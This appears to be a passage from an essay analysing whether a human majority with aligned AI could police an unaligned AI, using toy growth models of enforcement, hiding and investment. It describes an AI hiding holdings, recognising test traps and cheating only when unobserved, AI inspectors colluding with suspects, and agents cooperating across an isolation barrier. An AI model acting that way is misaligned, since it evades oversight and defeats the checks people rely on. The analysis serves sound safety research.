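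A failure in training is the hardest of these to deal with, because teaching an AI to obey the law is an alignment problem. An AI that only pretends to value the law during training will look the same to its developer as one that actually values it.

### What a majority could do to a minority

Christiano's post on the strategy-stealing assumption, that people can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, describes an exception that fits the ethical company. The assumption fails if people have scruples about how they acquire resources, because an unscrupulous AI then has options they will not use. The exception does not apply if the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous, because a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it.

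In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that if matching unaligned AI proved too hard, it might be better for governments to coordinate to prevent it from arising. As an alternative, he mentioned that someone could gain enough of an advantage to take over the world and prevent it, which most people would consider dangerous in itself.

Stopping an opponent takes more cooperation than copying it. In Taylor's proof, only members of the same small group have to act together. Suppressing an unaligned AI is a joint project that benefits everyone, so each group would prefer to leave the work to the others. OECD members had the same problem with their ban on bribery, which over half did little or nothing to enforce.

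Critics doubt that people would manage to enforce rules on unaligned AI. They expect laws, customs, taboos and quarrels to hold people back, while an unaligned AI could follow a single plan. It could also cause wars, epidemics or food shortages that would hurt people much more than machines, and people could not retaliate in kind. These are strong reasons to doubt that people could copy its strategy, but weaker reasons to doubt that they could stop it, because laws and customs also help large numbers of people act together. A government can collect taxes, search buildings and shut down computers because most citizens accept its authority.

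Carlsmith described further handicaps in his talk. People may have to use resources to protect their fragile bodies. They may reject a strategy because it causes suffering, or lose time thinking about whether it does, while a less reflective rival goes ahead. They may also use more resources to make sure their successors share their values.

Carlsmith said the usual remedy is to limit the competition. Governments might ban the creation of AI systems that want only to grow and consume, or restrict how fast anyone can reproduce, expand or build up weapons. He found this frightening and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. An authority strong enough to impose such limits could become totalitarian, or it could be incompetent and hostile to anything new. It would also have to foresee threats and prevent conflicts within itself. Carlsmith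 still concluded that the best futures would probably need a good deal of control, at least over AI systems that want only to grow.

One reader of the talk thought such control might often be unnecessary. The reader estimated a chance of perhaps 80% that defenders would have the advantage in space, which would let peaceful groups hold what they had. On that estimate, leaving the competition unrestricted would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. But the same reader pointed out that unless somebody policed the whole of space, some technologies might let an agent with few resources destroy everything, even if others owned 99% of it.

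### How much enforcement would be enough

This example uses invented figures to show how much the majority would have to do. The holders of aligned AI begin with 99 units of resources, which grow by 40% each period, while an unaligned AI begins with one unit, which grows by 50%. The unaligned AI's holdings rise by about 7% a period relative to the others', and the two sides are level after about 67 periods.

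An enforcer can stop this by taking about 6.7% of the unaligned AI's holdings each period. In the first period, those holdings grow from 1 to 1.5 units. The enforcer takes 0.1, leaving 1.4, so they grow by 40%, the same as everyone else's. The aligned side has 138.6 units by then, so it could spend as much on enforcement as the unaligned AI owns and use only about 1% of its own holdings.

If the aligned side grows at a rate g and the unaligned AI at a faster rate u, the enforcer must take

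1 − (1 + g)/(1 + u)

of the AI's holdings each period. The table keeps the aligned side's growth at 40%.

| Growth of the unaligned AI per period | Periods until the sides are level | Share the enforcer must take each period |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67 | 6.7% |
| 100% | 13 | 30% |
| 300% | Between 4 and 5 | 65% |

Enforcers have much less time to correct mistakes when a rival grows faster. Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests went undetected for more than six years. If a period is a year and the unaligned AI doubles its holdings every year, it owns about 8% of everything after six years. If its holdings grow by 300% a year, it has overtaken everyone else by then.

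Secrecy makes enforcement harder because the enforcer can take only what it finds. If the AI always hides half of its holdings, the enforcer has to take 13.3% of the visible half. If it hides more than 14/15 of them, even taking everything visible is not enough.

A single successful raid would not end the problem. If the enforcer seizes 99% of the AI's holdings at the start but misses the remaining 0.01 units, the AI still catches up with the aligned side after about 133 periods. The raid only doubles the time the AI takes to catch up, so the enforcer would need to keep searching.

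However, a hidden AI cannot easily advertise for customers or borrow from a bank, and the owners of stolen computers may discover and remove it. If secrecy slows its growth from 50% to 45%, it needs about 131 periods to catch up. If secrecy slows its growth below 40%, it falls behind even if the enforcer never takes anything from it. An enforcer that cannot find an unaligned AI may therefore still contain it by making open trade impossible and computers hard to steal.

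The majority could also lose its lead by handing resources to an unaligned AI. Christiano worried that people would do this because it seemed like a good idea at the time. In the example, an investor earns 50% from the unaligned AI and 40% elsewhere. If the aligned side transfers 0.5% of its holdings each period to earn the higher return, the two sides have equal holdings after about 35 periods, roughly half the original time. The enforcer would have to restrict investors as well as the AI.

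An unaligned AI could outgrow everyone without breaking any law, by selling better products. Taking 6.7% of its holdings each period would then be a tax rather than a penalty. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein recommend need not prevent such a tax, since governments tax companies without abolishing their property. But an AI with the same rights as a company could hire lawyers, lobby against the tax or threaten to move. Carmakers got relief from a similar cost when a 2025 law ended fuel-economy fines.

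### When the police are also AI

An enforcer trying to keep up with fast-growing AI systems would have to use AI itself. If a fifth of its AI inspectors were secretly unaligned and ignored every breach, the others would have to take 8.3% of the holdings they inspected instead of 6.7%. That seems manageable if the inspectors fail separately, like corrupt police officers, but copies of the same model are more likely to fail together. If an enforcer uses one model for every inspection, and that model has a 10% chance of being unaligned, there is a 10% chance that no inspection works.

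Using a second model to check the first would reduce that risk to 1% if their failures were unrelated. Their failures would probably be related, though, because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

An unaligned inspector would not necessarily help an unaligned suspect. If their goals differed, the inspector might report the suspect to get a reward or remove a competitor. But a human supervisor would then be relying on the inspector's interests rather than its honesty, and the two AI systems might do better by making a deal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated across a barrier meant to isolate them, although they had similar goals, which makes cooperation easier.

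Success in enforcing rules on unaligned AI depends heavily on whether people can align the AI systems they use for enforcement. If they can, the majority can have AI police that are as capable as the systems they pursue and far outnumber them. If they can't, spending more on AI enforcement may only give more power to systems that nobody can trust. Christiano warns that a government in this position might have to send unaligned systems to punish other unaligned systems.

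### Breaches that nobody recognises

In the cases so far, the enforcer could recognize a breach. Emissions inspectors could compare a car's exhaust with a legal limit, but much of the work people give to AI has no such limit. Consider an AI that chooses suppliers for a company and always picks one that it secretly controls, at prices 2% above the best alternative. The records would show ordinary purchases, and an investigator might have to understand the market as well as the AI does to notice the problem. Dai objects that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, which is also a reason to doubt that they could ban it.

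Inspectors can partly avoid this problem by testing the AI in situations where they know the right answer. That works only if the AI cannot tell when it is being tested. Some agents in simulated markets had already reasoned that their customers were not real.

Suppose that one in ten chances to cheat is a trap set by inspectors. An AI that cannot recognise traps has a 10% chance of being caught, so cheating is unprofitable if the penalty is more than ten times the gain. Suppose instead that the AI recognises nine traps out of ten, never mistakes a real opportunity for a trap, and cheats only when it sees no sign of one. Its chance of being caught falls to about 1.1%, and the penalty must be more than about 91 times the gain to deter it. If the AI could gain control of a tenth of the world's resources by cheating, no penalty would be 91 times the gain.

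Unlike inspectors of businesses, inspectors of AI can repeat a test thousands of times on copies of the same model. If the AI fails to recognize one trap in ten and therefore cheats, the chance that it gets through 50 traps without cheating is about 0.5%. Inspectors can also learn something about every other copy from a single failure, whereas they learn little about other garages from catching one dishonest mechanic. A developer could then withdraw the model everywhere.

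An AI that knew some opportunities to misbehave were tests might behave well unless it was almost certain that an opportunity was real, or wait for one large enough to be worth the risk. Large opportunities are the hardest to fake. An auditor can test a garage with a car that really is dirty, but nobody can give an AI control of an army or a power grid just to see what it does.

The proposals for law-following AI also face this difficulty. O'Keefe's agent must give its adviser all the relevant information without bias, and a regulator would have to find out whether it does. If the agent leaves something out, the adviser may have no way of knowing.

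### Enforcers that no longer need the people they protect

An enforcer can also lose the will to act. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control over their institutions without any AI system seizing power. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and also because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human needs.

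These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and can spend more on lobbying. Governments loosen the rules on AI to attract those companies, which encourages other companies to replace their staff with AI. Each decision may seem reasonable to whoever makes it, and every AI involved may be doing what its owner asked.

Dependence on tax revenue from businesses run by AI could weaken enforcement. If these businesses supply 3% of a government's revenue, and a strict rule would drive a third of them abroad, the rule costs the government 1% of its revenue. If they supply 60%, the same rule costs 20%. The rule prevents the same harm in both cases, but in the second the government has a strong financial reason not to enforce it, similar to the reason New York's garages had to be lenient.

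One reply is that people with aligned AI could prevent this. An AI that served its user would warn her that she was losing influence, and might help her organise with others or vote more effectively. If nearly everyone dislikes the outcome, it is the kind of problem Carlsmith thinks coordination can solve. He also suggests that worries about losing power after the alignment problem is solved are best understood as worries about the remaining alignment tax.

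The reply is weaker if some people benefit. The owners of the largest AI companies might gain power, with help from their aligned AI systems, while everyone else lost it. The rest would have to use their remaining votes and money before these stopped mattering.

States that live on oil are a rough comparison, because they too can fund themselves without taxing their citizens heavily. Many are autocracies. Norway is not, and it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. If the comparison holds, the institutions in place when a government starts to live on AI revenue matter a great deal.
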